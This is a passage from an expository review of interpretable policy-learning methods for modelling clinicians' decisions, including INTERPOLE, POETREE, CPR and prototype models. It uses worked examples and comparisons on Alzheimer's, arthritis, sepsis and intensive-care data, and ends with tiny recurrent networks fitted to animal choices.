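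With three stages, two actions and 12 possible observations, the whole model has at most 100 numbers. A person could work through every step by hand, though most readers would look at a picture instead. Hüyük and colleagues draw each belief as a point in a triangle with one stage at each corner, so a patient's history traces a path across the triangle and each action corresponds to a region of it.

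The belief can be wrong, because *T* and *O* describe how the doctor thinks, which may differ from how the disease behaves. In one simulation, the doctors underestimated how often a test misses the disease and declared a patient healthy once they were about 90% confident. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold, whereas a method that first estimated how the disease and the test really behave put it at about 70%. The simulation favoured INTERPOLE, since the doctors updated their beliefs exactly as it assumes. There is no record of real doctors' beliefs to check its estimates against. Hüyük and colleagues report that 6.5% of ADNI patients seem to have had a scan later than they should have, but the study's timetable could also explain such delays.

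The main restriction is that each action has only one mean vector. With two actions, the boundary between them is a single straight line across the triangle. With more actions, each region is still convex with straight sides, so an action that is most likely at two beliefs is also most likely at every belief between them.

Pace and colleagues argue that INTERPOLE therefore can't describe doctors who scan patients with mild impairment and stop once they have diagnosed dementia, because "no scan" would need separate regions. This isn't strictly true with three stages, since one straight line can separate the corner for mild impairment from the other two. The mean vectors in the example do this, giving a scan a probability of 0.4% when the doctor is certain the patient is normal, 99.6% when certain of mild impairment and 20% when certain of dementia.

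INTERPOLE cannot represent a doctor who scans while unsure and stops once sure, whatever the diagnosis. At each corner of the belief triangle, the doctor is certain of one of the three stages, and every belief is a weighted average of the corners. If "no scan" is the likelier action at all three corners, it is therefore the likelier action everywhere in the triangle. The same problem arises with only two stages, healthy and ill, because the belief is then a single probability and "scan" would have to occupy the middle of a line with "no scan" at both ends. Giving "no scan" a second mean vector would solve the problem, but adding more records would not.

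INTERPOLE suits diseases with a few agreed stages and a modest number of possible test results. Someone has to name the stages beforehand, which is easy for dementia and much harder for a patient in intensive care with dozens of changing measurements.

### POETREE: a tree that passes on a history

Pace and colleagues keep the familiar shape of a decision tree but make it soft and recurrent. In a soft tree, each node weighs all the inputs and sends the case down both branches with some probability. The probability of the right-hand branch at node *n* is

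*p*_*n*(*x*) = σ(*w*_*n* · *x* + *b*_*n*)

where *x* contains the present observation *z* and a short list of numbers *h*, the history vector, that stands for everything earlier. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the way.

A soft version of the three-leaf scan policy might have two nodes. The first node's score is 2 × (any impairment) + *h* − 1.5, and the second's is 4 × (dementia) − 2. For a patient with a questionable rating and a history value of 0.5, the first score is 1, so the case goes right with probability 0.73. The second score is −2, so it goes right again with probability 0.12.

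| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Probability of a scan at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Questionable | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Dementia | 0.09 | 0.1 |

This tree can give two different probabilities of a scan. Pace and colleagues take the policy's decision from the most probable leaf, which gives 0.8. When they describe how confident the policy is, they average over all the leaves, which gives 0.58. Anyone comparing Brier scores for soft trees needs to know which of the two a paper used.

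Each leaf outputs a set of action probabilities, a new history vector, and a prediction of the next observation. At the next visit, the same tree runs again with the history vector as an input. The prediction is intended to capture what the doctor expects to happen. During training, it has to be close to the true next observation and lead to a similar next action. A scan then looks to have been of little use if it showed little change and the prediction had already suggested as much. The predictions were off by about 13% on average on ADNI and 26% on the intensive-care data.

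The tree grows during training:

1. Start with one node and two leaves, and train them.
2. Replace a leaf with a new node and two new leaves, which start from the old leaf's values plus some random noise.
3. Train the new part. Keep the split if predictions improve on separate validation records, and otherwise restore the leaf for good.
4. When there are no more leaves to try, train the whole tree together.
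5. Remove the branches that validation patients are unlikely to reach.

Trees grown in this way had about 40% fewer parameters than fixed trees of the same depth.

In the standard version, each leaf has a fixed history vector, and only the most probable leaf passes its vector on. A tree with eight leaves can therefore pass on at most eight different histories, so it can record that a patient's last scan result was low, but not the patient's highest temperature so far. Pace and colleagues also tried leaves that compute the new vector from the old one and the latest observation. On ADNI, the most elaborate version had 847 parameters on average and an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.77, while the fixed version had 130 parameters and an accuracy of 0.76.

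Pace and colleagues needed a more elaborate leaf for the simulated doctors who respond to any positive test in the last three visits. Four fixed leaves could express that rule: positive now, positive one visit ago, positive two visits ago, and none of these. Since they report that the fixed version was hard to optimise on these data, the obstacle was probably the training rather than the form of the policy.

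The policy is shown to a doctor as an ordinary tree for one patient at one visit. Each node keeps one observed variable and adds the history's contribution to its constant, so its threshold depends on the patient's past. For example, if the variable has a weight of 2 and the constant is −1.2, the case takes the right branch when the variable is above 0.6. If the history raises the constant to −0.8, the threshold falls to 0.4. A doctor can read the threshold but can't tell why it has that value, because the numbers in the history vector have no clinical meaning.

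POETREE suits decisions that follow cut-offs and depend on a few distinct kinds of history. Pace and colleagues don't expect it to work for histories as complex as speech or language.

Later work on soft trees has changed what the nodes and leaves contain. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) makes the branching steep enough to be nearly yes-or-no, then converts the tree into one where each node tests a weighted sum of variables. Such a tree could express the diagonal rule with a single node, though a node that weighs twenty variables is hard to read. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) addresses that problem with training that favours nodes dominated by a few variables.

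In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) argue that people think in plans, while a decision tree usually shows only the next action. Each leaf of their trees outputs several future actions. In one version, the agent averages the actions its recent plans proposed for the current step, giving newer plans more weight. In the other, it takes only the first action and displays the rest as a forecast, which it may abandon at the next step. Their best trees matched neural networks in three of four simulated tasks. However, the trees learned from reward, so this result doesn't show how well such trees would match a demonstrator's actions.

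### Contextualized Policy Recovery: a new rule for every visit

A history that only moves thresholds has a limited effect on how a doctor reads today's results. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, let the history change the weight of every observation. In their model, CPR, a recurrent network reads all the earlier observations and actions and outputs the coefficients of a logistic regression, which the policy then applies to the present observation:

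θ_*t* = *g*(*x*_1, *a*_1, …, *x*_*t*−1, *a*_*t*−1)

P(action at visit *t*) = σ(θ_*t* · *x*_*t*)

Here *g* is the recurrent network, *x*_*t* is the current observation and θ_*t* is the list of coefficients, including a constant. The network does not take *x*_*t* as input, so the current observation affects the decision only through the readable rule.

This example uses invented coefficients for a decision about antibiotics in intensive care. Temperature and creatinine (a blood marker that rises when the kidneys work poorly) are measured in standard deviations from the average.

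| | Constant | Temperature | Creatinine | Probability if temperature is 1 and creatinine is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antibiotics yesterday | −1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Antibiotics yesterday | 2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.67 |

Deuschel and colleagues found in real records that once patients are on antibiotics, high creatinine becomes a reason to stop. They suggest that doctors worry more about side effects after treatment has started.

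*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) explains why generated coefficients are good at reversing an observation's effect when the context changes, though it studies control tasks, not readability. A standard network that receives the context as an extra input can usually reverse the effect only indirectly, by dividing the possible inputs into many small regions. Generated coefficients depend on the context and multiply the observation, so the effect reverses when a coefficient changes sign.

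CPR can therefore express a rule that no single weighted sum can. In one simulation, the agent acted on low values if the previous value was low and on high values if the previous value was high, and Deuschel and colleagues report that CPR recovered this rule closely. CPR still fails when such a rule depends on two signs from the same visit, because its rule for any one visit is a weighted sum. At the first visit there is no history, so every patient gets the same rule unless the network also receives fixed facts such as age and sex.

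The rule is readable, but a black box produced it. A doctor can see that creatinine counts against antibiotics for this patient today, but not which part of the patient's history caused the rule to treat it that way. No one can read the whole policy either, because there may be as many rules as histories.

In principle, the network could set every coefficient except the constant to zero and put its own prediction into the constant. The policy would then match actions as well as a black box that sees only the past, but its rule, though easy to read, would explain nothing. CPR doesn't go that far on the antibiotic data, but Deuschel and colleagues found that, of all the coefficients, the constant differed most between groups of patients. It was positive for those who had been on antibiotics and negative for those who had not. A high action-matching score therefore doesn't show that the predictions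 depend much on today's observations. One can test this by replacing those observations with average values and measuring how much the predictions change.

Deuschel and colleagues also asked whether a generated rule is better than an explanation extracted from an ordinary recurrent network. They simulated decisions with known coefficients and compared CPR's coefficients with the network's gradients, which measure how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. CPR's coefficients were closer to the true values, but the simulated agent used logistic rules with history-dependent coefficients, the form CPR assumes.

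Their "global" version makes the past more visible by giving every earlier observation a coefficient of its own:

log-odds at visit *t* = θ_*t* · *x*_*t* + μ_*t*

μ_*t* = α β_*t*−1 · [*x*_*t*−1, *a*_*t*−1] + (1 − α) μ_*t*−1

The log-odds are the score that σ turns into a probability. The running total μ collects the effects of earlier visits, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest of them counts. Written out, the score is

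θ_*t* · *x*_*t* + α β_*t*−1 · [*x*_*t*−1, *a*_*t*−1] + α(1 − α) β_*t*−2 · [*x*_*t*−2, *a*_*t*−2] + …

With α at 0.5, the last visit has a factor of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the one before that 0.125. A reader can see how much yesterday's temperature added to today's score. On the antibiotic data, this version's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the ordinary version's, and on ADNI it was no lower.

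But networks still generate the coefficients θ and β from earlier history, so a past observation affects the score both directly and by changing later coefficients. Suppose yesterday's temperature was 1, its coefficient β is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so its visible contribution is 0.3. The same reading also led the network to lower today's temperature coefficient from 1.0 to 0.4. If today's temperature is 2, the score is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If yesterday's temperature had been 0, the score would have been 2.0. Yesterday's reading therefore lowered the score by 0.9, although the breakdown shows it adding 0.3. The global version gives an exact breakdown of the score, but it doesn't show what the score would have been with a different past.

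When there are few possible histories, a builder may not need CPR's network. On ADNI, Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for every combination of context features at each visit and reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for CPR. CPR is more useful when histories are too varied to fit a separate model for each and an observation's meaning changes during treatment.

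### Prototype models: deciding by likeness to past patients

Prototype models explain a choice by comparing it to a similar case, as a doctor may recall a similar patient. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduced ProSeNet, a prototype model for sequences. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) applied it to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

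The model first passes the patient's history *h* through a neural network, the encoder *e*, which turns it into a point in an abstract space. It then measures how close this point is to each of a small number of stored points, the prototypes:

similarity to prototype *j* = exp(−‖*z*_*j* − *e*(*h*)‖²)

The similarity is 1 for an identical point and approaches 0 as distance grows. A weighted sum of the similarities, plus a constant, gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.2 and 1.5, which give similarities of 0.82 and 0.22. If the weights for treatment are 3 and −2 and the constant is −1, treatment scores 3 × 0.82 − 2 × 0.22 − 1 = 1.0. If the alternative always scores zero, treatment has a probability of 0.73.

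Training can move a prototype to a point that corresponds to no real patient, so the algorithm periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded history from the training records. A doctor can then look up that patient. One of the ten sepsis prototypes was a patient who received low doses of fluids and of drugs to raise blood pressure throughout, and another was a patient whom doctors treated more aggressively.

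If a new patient resembles all ten prototypes to some extent, the explanation is hard to follow. Matsson and Johansson therefore kept only the two largest similarities for each prediction and set the others to zero.

A prototype model can have several prototypes for the same action, which removes INTERPOLE's main restriction. One "no scan" prototype can represent a healthy patient and another a patient with an established diagnosis, with "scan" prototypes in between. If a patient is unlike every prototype, all the similarities are close to zero and the probabilities depend almost entirely on the constants. The model still outputs a prediction in this case, so users need to check the similarities too.

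The prototypes show which cases the model treats as alike but not why, because the encoder remains a black box. A doctor who sees that the model matched a new patient to a former one may assume that blood pressure was the reason, when the network relied on something else. Prototypes suit data with many variables and users who are good at reading whole cases.

A related design adds prototypes, which are example situations, to an agent that has already learned a task. Prototype-Wrapper Networks keep the agent's encoder and replace its last step with comparisons to these prototypes, which people usually had to choose by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026) automate this choice in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They train a small network to group situations in which the agent acts alike, find a central point for each group and use the nearest real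 situation as the prototype. They report performance similar to that of hand-chosen prototypes. But each action gets only one prototype, so if an agent brakes for both red lights and pedestrians, the prototype for braking can illustrate only one of those reasons.

### Mixtures of simple controllers

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, also compare the present situation with stored examples, but they do it without an encoder. Their policies control simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at each joint. The policy is a short list of rules of the form "if the state is close to example *k*, take action *k*". Several rules can apply at once, so the policy blends their actions:

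φ_*k* = exp(−τ‖*s* − *s*_*k*‖²)

share of rule *k* = *c*_*k* φ_*k* / (1 + Σ_*j* *c*_*j* φ_*j*)

Here *s* is the robot's state, *s*_*k* is the stored example, τ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and *c*_*k* is the rule's importance. The average action is the sum of each rule's action times its share, and the policy adds random variation during learning.

The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero, meaning "do nothing". Suppose two rules have importances of 10 and 5, similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, and actions of +1 and −0.5. Their shares are 8/9.5 = 0.84 and 0.5/9.5 = 0.05, the default has the remaining 0.11, and the average action is 0.82. When the robot is far from every example, the default's share is close to 1. This stops small changes in the state from changing the action wildly, and an observer can see from the default's share that the situation is unfamiliar.

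Akrour and colleagues require each example to be a state that the robot actually reached. This makes training harder, because the algorithm has to search among recorded states instead of adjusting the examples smoothly. Dropping the requirement often led to higher rewards. However, some examples then showed robots in unnatural positions, with limbs passing through each other, and the separate rules no longer helped explain the movement.

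With real states, ten examples were enough for a four-legged robot with a 28-number state to learn to walk. The policy had 378 parameters, against 6,544 for a neural network. In a one-legged hopping robot, three of the ten rules controlled most of the motion: one pushed off, one turned the ankle and one handled the landing. Training with so few rules from the start failed, so the redundant ones had to be removed by hand. Policies this small earned less reward than neural networks on all seven tasks.

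The policy measures distance on the robot's actual state, so a person can check why it treats two situations as alike. However, straight-line distance gives differences in all variables equal weight, and Akrour and colleagues say it may not suit more complex inputs such as images. Blending also causes problems when two opposite actions are both good. If one rule steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, blending them equally sends the robot straight into it. The form suits repetitive movements that divide into a few phases.

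### Matching the form to the task

Practical limits may rule out some forms of policy before their accuracy is compared. The published version of CPR handles only two actions, so Matsson and colleagues could use it for the yes-or-no scan decisions in ADNI, but not for arthritis, with 8 treatment options, or sepsis, with 25. Prototype models and recurrent trees handled all three. The choice also depends on how the policy will be used. In 2025, Matsson and colleagues proposed deriving treatment recommendations directly from a readable model of clinicians' choices. With this approach, anything hidden in the model is also hidden in the recommendations.

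| Form | What a person can read | What stays hidden | What the form cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | Every test that leads to an action | Nothing, if the tree is small | Sloping boundaries, except as a staircase |
| Weighted sum or risk score | The weight of each input | Nothing, if there are few inputs | Effects that depend on another input, unless someone adds a combined input |
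| INTERPOLE | The belief about the disease and the region for each action | Whether the doctor really held that belief | One action in separate regions, such as "stop once sure of any diagnosis" |
| POETREE | A tree for this patient at this visit | What the history vector means | With fixed leaves, more distinct histories than there are leaves |
| CPR | The weight of each of today's observations | Why the history led to those weights | Interactions between today's observations |
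| CPR, global version | The same, plus a weight for each past observation | How past observations changed the later weights | Interactions between today's observations |
| Prototype model | The most similar past patients and their influence | Why the encoder treats patients as alike | Distinctions between patients who are unlike every prototype |
| Mixture of simple controllers | The example states and the action for each | Nothing, if there are few rules | A choice between opposite actions in the same state |

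## Summarising the past

A readable policy that depends on a patient's history has to summarise that history, because nobody could read a rule with a separate entry for every possible past. Such policies often lose more accuracy in summarising the history than in the rule that turns the summary into an action.

The most direct evidence comes from a simple game. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, studied 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payoffs drifted over time. Psychologists usually model this kind of learning with one value per option, which moves part of the way towards each new reward:

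new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The best hand-made model of this type also included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or switch choices. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced its parts with neural networks, one step at a time. They fitted every model to the choices of 690 people and tested it on those of 86 others. Guessing would get 25% of choices right.

| Model | Choices predicted |
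|---|---|
| Best hand-made model | 60.6% |
| Same memory, with neural networks as the update rules | 60.8% |
| Update rules also receive the stored values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate recurrent memories for rewards and for actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

A more flexible rule gained almost nothing while the memory stayed the same, and a richer memory closed the whole gap.

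People were also more likely to repeat a choice after its reward had risen than after it had fallen, whereas the hand-made model showed the opposite pattern. An example suggests why. If α is 0.5 and the starting value is 50, a fall in reward from 80 to 60 leaves a value of 62.5, but a rise from 40 to 60 leaves only 52.5. The model is therefore more likely to repeat the choice whose reward fell. Once the model has merged the two rewards into one number, no later rule can recover the trend.

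The study had more than 600,000 recorded choices, and the recurrent network's lead grew with the amount of data. Someone training a model on a few thousand patients may gain less from giving it a detailed memory of the past.

### Four ways to represent earlier visits

The simplest policy uses only the current observations. Truncation keeps the last few visits in full. Aggregation reduces each variable's whole history to one number, such as its total, average or maximum. Finally, a model can learn its own summary, as recurrent networks, POETREE and prototype models do.

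In their 2024 comparison, Matsson and colleagues illustrate truncation and aggregation with an arthritis patient whose disease activity over five visits is 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1. At the fifth visit, the possible summaries are:

| Summary | Input to the policy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Present value | 9.1 | Everything earlier |
| Last three visits | 7.2, 8.4, 9.1 | The peak at the second visit |
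| Maximum | 10.5 | When the peak occurred, and the recent rise |
| Average | 8.0 | The order of the values |
| Total | 39.9 | The order, and whether the total is high because of severe disease or many visits |

For a yes-or-no variable, the maximum shows whether something has ever happened, and the total shows at how many visits it was recorded. The same patient has a record of cancer at the second and third visits only, so the maximum is 1 and the total is 2. The main attraction of hand-made summaries like these is that readers can understand them without knowing any machine learning. But someone has to choose the summaries, and a poor choice can discard information the doctor relied on.

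Truncation is also a problem at the start of a record, because there are no earlier visits to include. Matsson and colleagues copied the first visit's observations backwards and entered a default previous action, such as "no MRI scan". A policy's explanation for a first visit can therefore refer to earlier values that were filled in rather than observed.

### A comparison on four medical tasks

Matsson and colleagues compared these options on four sets of patient records.

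| Decision | Patients | Possible actions | Median decisions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to order a scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | 2 | 3 |
| Which class of drug to give for rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | 8 | 5 |
| Doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis | 20,932 | 25 | 13 |
| Doses of fluids and sedatives for chronic lung disease in intensive care | 7,977 | 25 | 18 |

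They tested eight representations of the patient:

- the present observations
- the previous action
- both of these together
- aggregates of the whole history
- the present observations, previous action and aggregates
- the same, plus one earlier step
- the same, plus two earlier steps
- the full history, for models that learn their own summary

The table below gives the average AUROC on test patients as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. The aggregates are totals.

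| Model and inputs | Alzheimer's scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, present observations | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary neural network, present observations | 55.6 | 61.1 | 84.1 | 78.8 |
| Tree, previous action | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Tree, present observations and previous action | 54.3 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Tree, totals | 64.9 | 92.0 | 85.2 | 89.3 |
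| Best tree with hand-made history features | 65.4 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 96.8 |
| Recurrent tree, full history | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| Prototype model, full history | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Recurrent network, full history | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

A tree without history trails the recurrent network by 14 to 38 points. A neural network with the same inputs does only 2 to 6 points better than the tree, so most of the loss comes from the missing history. With hand-made history features, the tree comes within about 3 points of the recurrent network on every task, and on lung disease it is slightly ahead.

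The "best tree" row slightly overstates how well trees do, because it takes the highest test score from several sets of features. But a builder could have chosen one set in advance and done almost as well. Trees given the present observations, the previous action and the totals score 65.0, 96.5, 92.3 and 96.7. Adding one or two earlier steps in full changes these scores by at most 0.4 points.

The remaining gap has different causes in different tasks. In sepsis, an ordinary neural network with hand-made features reaches 95.5, against the recurrent network's 95.7, so the features contain nearly everything the recurrent network uses, and the tree's shortfall comes from its form or training. For Alzheimer's scans, the ordinary network reaches 66.8, about midway between the best tree and the recurrent network, so better features might still help. Contextualized Policy Recovery, which Matsson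 and colleagues could test only on this task, scored 68.7.

The choice of aggregate mattered a lot for Alzheimer's scans and very little elsewhere. With the present observations and previous action also available, a tree scored 65.0 using totals, 58.2 using averages and 54.4 using maxima, possibly because totals show how many visits a patient has had. If a patient has been rated normal twice and questionable once, the present visit must be the third. Averages and maxima usually hide this number, which could be informative because the study's timetable determines many of the procedures. If so, part of the tree's improvement reflects the schedule rather than how doctors judge patients.

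Matsson and colleagues did little tuning on any of the models. For each type of model and set of inputs, they tried five random combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They repeated this on five splits of the patients and averaged the results. Five combinations are probably enough for a plain tree, which has few settings, but may be too few for the more elaborate models. Differences of less than a point are therefore not a good reason to choose one form over another.

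### When the last treatment predicts the next

A decision tree given only the drug an arthritis patient was already taking scores 94.7, and logistic regression and a neural network score the same with that input. A recurrent network given the full history, including 33 other variables recorded at each visit, scores only 96.8.

Treatment usually continues from one visit to the next, so a policy can match most of doctors' decisions by repeating the previous one. Suppose half of all patients take a certain drug. Of those taking it now, 90% were taking it at the previous visit, compared with 10% of those not taking it now. A policy that predicts "same as last time" is right in 90% of cases and has an AUROC of 0.9. But it is wrong whenever a doctor starts or stops the drug, and if it made the decisions itself, no patient would ever change treatment.

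A high action-matching score can therefore be very poor evidence of how doctors choose treatments. It should be reported with the score for the previous action alone and a separate score for decisions where the action changed. In arthritis, Matsson and colleagues compared the recurrent network's predictions at visits where treatment changed with those of a logistic regression that used the present observations and previous treatment. The two models agreed in most cases, but the regression tended to confuse a rarer drug combination with more common treatments. Such errors would barely affect an average over all visits.

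In the sepsis results, the previous action predicts the next one poorly in the first hours of care, when the patient's current condition matters more, but predicts it well later. Matsson and colleagues suggest this is because patients stabilise and doctors repeat what they were doing. Throughout treatment, trees using totals did better than trees using only current observations.

They also divided sepsis patients by the rate of change in their National Early Warning Score, a bedside measure of how ill someone is. The next table shows how far logistic regression fell short of the prototype model, as a percentage of AUROC.

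| Inputs to logistic regression | Improving quickly | Nearly steady (two groups) | Worsening quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present observations | 12.5% | 13.7% and 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Previous action | 10.5% | 7.1% and 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 3.9% and 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Both, plus totals and two earlier steps | 2.3% | 2.9% and 2.9% | 2.1% |

When the regression used only the previous action, it did worst on patients whose condition was changing quickly, whose treatment is likely to vary most. When it also used the current observations, it no longer did worse on these patients. A policy intended for deteriorating patients needs to be tested on them separately, because an average that includes steadier patients can hide its errors.

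### Predicting a change before choosing a treatment

The previous treatment also makes trees harder to read. In arthritis, a standard tree splits on the previous treatment near the top and then grows a separate branch for each drug. If high disease activity is a reason to change any treatment, the tree has to repeat the test for disease activity in each branch.

In 2025, Matsson and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the decision between two trees. One predicts whether the treatment will change. The other predicts the new treatment, and its training data contain only visits where a change took place. Let *s* be the first tree's probability of a change, *q*(*a*) the second tree's probability of treatment *a*, and *p* the previous treatment. The combined policy is

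π(*a*) = 1 − *s*, if *a* is the previous treatment

π(*a*) = *s* × *q*(*a*) / (1 − *q*(*p*)), for any other treatment

The division by 1 − *q*(*p*) is necessary because a leaf of the second tree can group patients who were leaving different drugs, so it may give some probability to the drug this patient already takes. The formula removes that probability and scales up the others.

Suppose a patient takes methotrexate, a common first drug for arthritis, and the first tree gives a 20% chance of a change. The second tree gives 20% to methotrexate, 50% to drug B and 30% to drug C.

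| Treatment | Calculation | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Drug B | 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Drug C | 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.075 |

A third tree handles the first visit, when patients in these records start one of the newer arthritis drugs. Most start with the same type, a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation, so the first choice is often easier to predict than later ones.

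Matsson and colleagues tested the design on data from 1,565 arthritis patients and 11,482 sepsis patients. They tuned the models more thoroughly than in 2024, using 30 candidate settings for each type of model and 50 splits of the data. Lower calibration error is better.

| Model | Arthritis AUROC | Arthritis calibration error | Sepsis AUROC | Sepsis calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 92.0 | 2.7 | 86.9 | 0.4 |
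| Change tree and treatment tree | 92.8 | 2.6 | 86.0 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus a first-visit tree | 94.9 | 1.3 | 86.8 | 0.5 |
| Recurrent network | 91.8 | 2.4 | 88.1 | 0.5 |

For arthritis, the three-tree policy beat the recurrent network by about 3 points and roughly halved the calibration error. Most of the improvement over a single tree came from the first-visit tree, which added 2.1 points, while separating change from choice added 0.8.

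The design did not help in sepsis. Arthritis patients see their doctor every few months, and whether to change the drug is a natural question at each visit. Intensive-care staff adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs continuously, and Matsson and colleagues point out that these decisions don't divide so easily into two steps. A small change in dose can count as a new treatment in the data even if the doctor sees it as part of the same plan.

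The arthritis result doesn't establish that trees are better than recurrent networks in general. The network scored slightly below even the single tree, which may reflect the small number of patients, and it didn't get the same division into steps, which might have helped it too. The scores also cover all decisions together, so they don't reveal how much better the policy became at predicting changes. (The 2024 and 2025 studies used different groups of patients, and their scores aren't directly comparable.)

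The trees are still informative. In the change tree, patients were more likely to switch if they were taking no arthritis drug or only a conventional one, and more likely still if their disease was active. For one large group, the probability of a change was below 7%. The treatment tree predicted that patients leaving a conventional drug would probably get a TNF inhibitor combined with a conventional drug. A single tree could contain the same information, but readers would have to piece it together from several branches.

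### Learning the summary inside a tree

POETREE avoids hand-made features by passing a learned history vector from one visit to the next. Pace and colleagues used the Alzheimer's data to compare a tree without memory against three ways of adding one. Five practising UK clinicians rated how well they could understand each model, from 0 to 10.

| History model | Parameters | Clinicians' rating | AUPRC | Brier score |
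|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 9.3 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent network feeding a tree | 253 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent tree feeding a second tree | 167 | 6.3 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Single recurrent tree (POETREE) | 122 | 8.3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The single recurrent tree matched actions about as well as the version with a recurrent network, and clinicians found it much easier to follow. Accuracy fell by less than 5% when Pace and colleagues reduced the history to one number. The observations in this test already include the result of any scan at the previous visit, so even the tree without a memory had some information about the past.

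The comparison lacks a plain tree with hand-made history features. In the 2024 study by Matsson and colleagues, such a tree reached 65.4 on Alzheimer's scans and the recurrent tree reached 62.8. The recurrent tree did far worse than the plain tree on the other three tasks. In sepsis, it scored 77.0, less than a tree with no history. In arthritis, it scored 90.0 with the full history, while a tree given only the previous treatment scored 94.7.

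These failures probably come from training. A recurrent tree that makes no use of its history vector is an ordinary soft tree, so nothing in its structure makes it worse than a tree without history. It has at least six settings of its own, including the maximum depth and the size of the history vector, and five random trials are too few to explore them well. But a builder may not have time for a longer search, and the plain tree did well with five trials too. Matsson and colleagues also scored the soft version of the recurrent tree, because converting it to the readable form "drastically reduced" its performance.

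The two papers report similar AUROCs for the recurrent tree in predicting Alzheimer's scans, 0.62 in Pace and colleagues' paper and 0.628 in the later one. Their results for the recurrent network differ more, at 0.59 and 0.680 respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the later study had slightly fewer patients but more variables, including age and education. Still, POETREE's apparent lead over a black box on this task may be due in large part to the choice of a weak black box.

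### Networks small enough to plot

A learned summary can also be readable if it contains very few numbers. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, *Nature*, 2025) fitted recurrent networks with as few as one to four units to the choices of individual animals. In one task, two monkeys chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often, and the better option changed without warning. Rats and mice did this task or more complicated versions of it.

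Each unit holds one number, *h*, which the network updates after every choice:

new *h* = *z* × old *h* + (1 − *z*) × *n*

Here *n* is a proposed new value and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the network keeps. The network calculates both from the latest choice, its outcome and the old values. If the old value *h* is 0.5, *z* is 0.8 and *n* is −0.5, the new value is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The network's next prediction depends only on the updated values, which are its entire memory.

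The best tiny network predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 conventional models Ji-An and colleagues tested. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and the most complicated mouse task needed four. Larger networks did no better. The tiny networks had more parameters than the conventional models (40 to 80 for one or two units, against 2 to 10), so their advantage came from flexible updating with a small memory. This is almost the reverse of the result from the four-option game, where flexible updating did not help until the memory grew. The animals' tasks were simpler, and a couple of numbers could hold most of the relevant information.

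A person would learn very little from reading the weights of even a one-unit network, so Ji-An and colleagues plotted its behaviour. The single unit stores only how strongly the animal currently prefers one option over the other. The plot shows this preference on the horizontal axis and how much it changes after a choice on the vertical axis. Each of the two options can be rewarded or unrewarded, so four curves describe the whole policy. For one monkey, the curves showed that an unrewarded choice moved the animal towards indifference and that an unexpected reward had a large effect. The curves also bent, which means that the speed of learning depended on the monkey's current preference, an effect that none of the conventional models included.

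For networks with two units, arrows on a flat map show how each outcome changes the two numbers. In one monkey's map, the value of an unrewarded option moved towards the value of the other option, although standard models have it fall towards zero. As an equation, this is

new value = old value + α × (other option's value − old value)

Suppose the monkey chooses an option with a value of 0.2 and gets nothing, while the other option has a value of 0.8. If α is 0.25, the chosen option's value rises to 0.35 even though it gave no reward, whereas a standard update at the same rate would lower it to 0.15. Ji-An and colleagues then built a conventional model with this rule, and it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a demanding test of readability, because the rule the researchers read from the network had to reproduce most of its accuracy.

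The method has limits that matter outside these experiments. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal to beat conventional models. In one mouse task, Ji-An and colleagues cut this from 3,000 to 350 by first training a large network on all the animals and then fitting a tiny one to its probabilities for a single animal. Networks for human choices in more complicated games needed 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in two dimensions. The researchers summarised these networks with linear regressions, which are easier to read but only approximate what the networks do.

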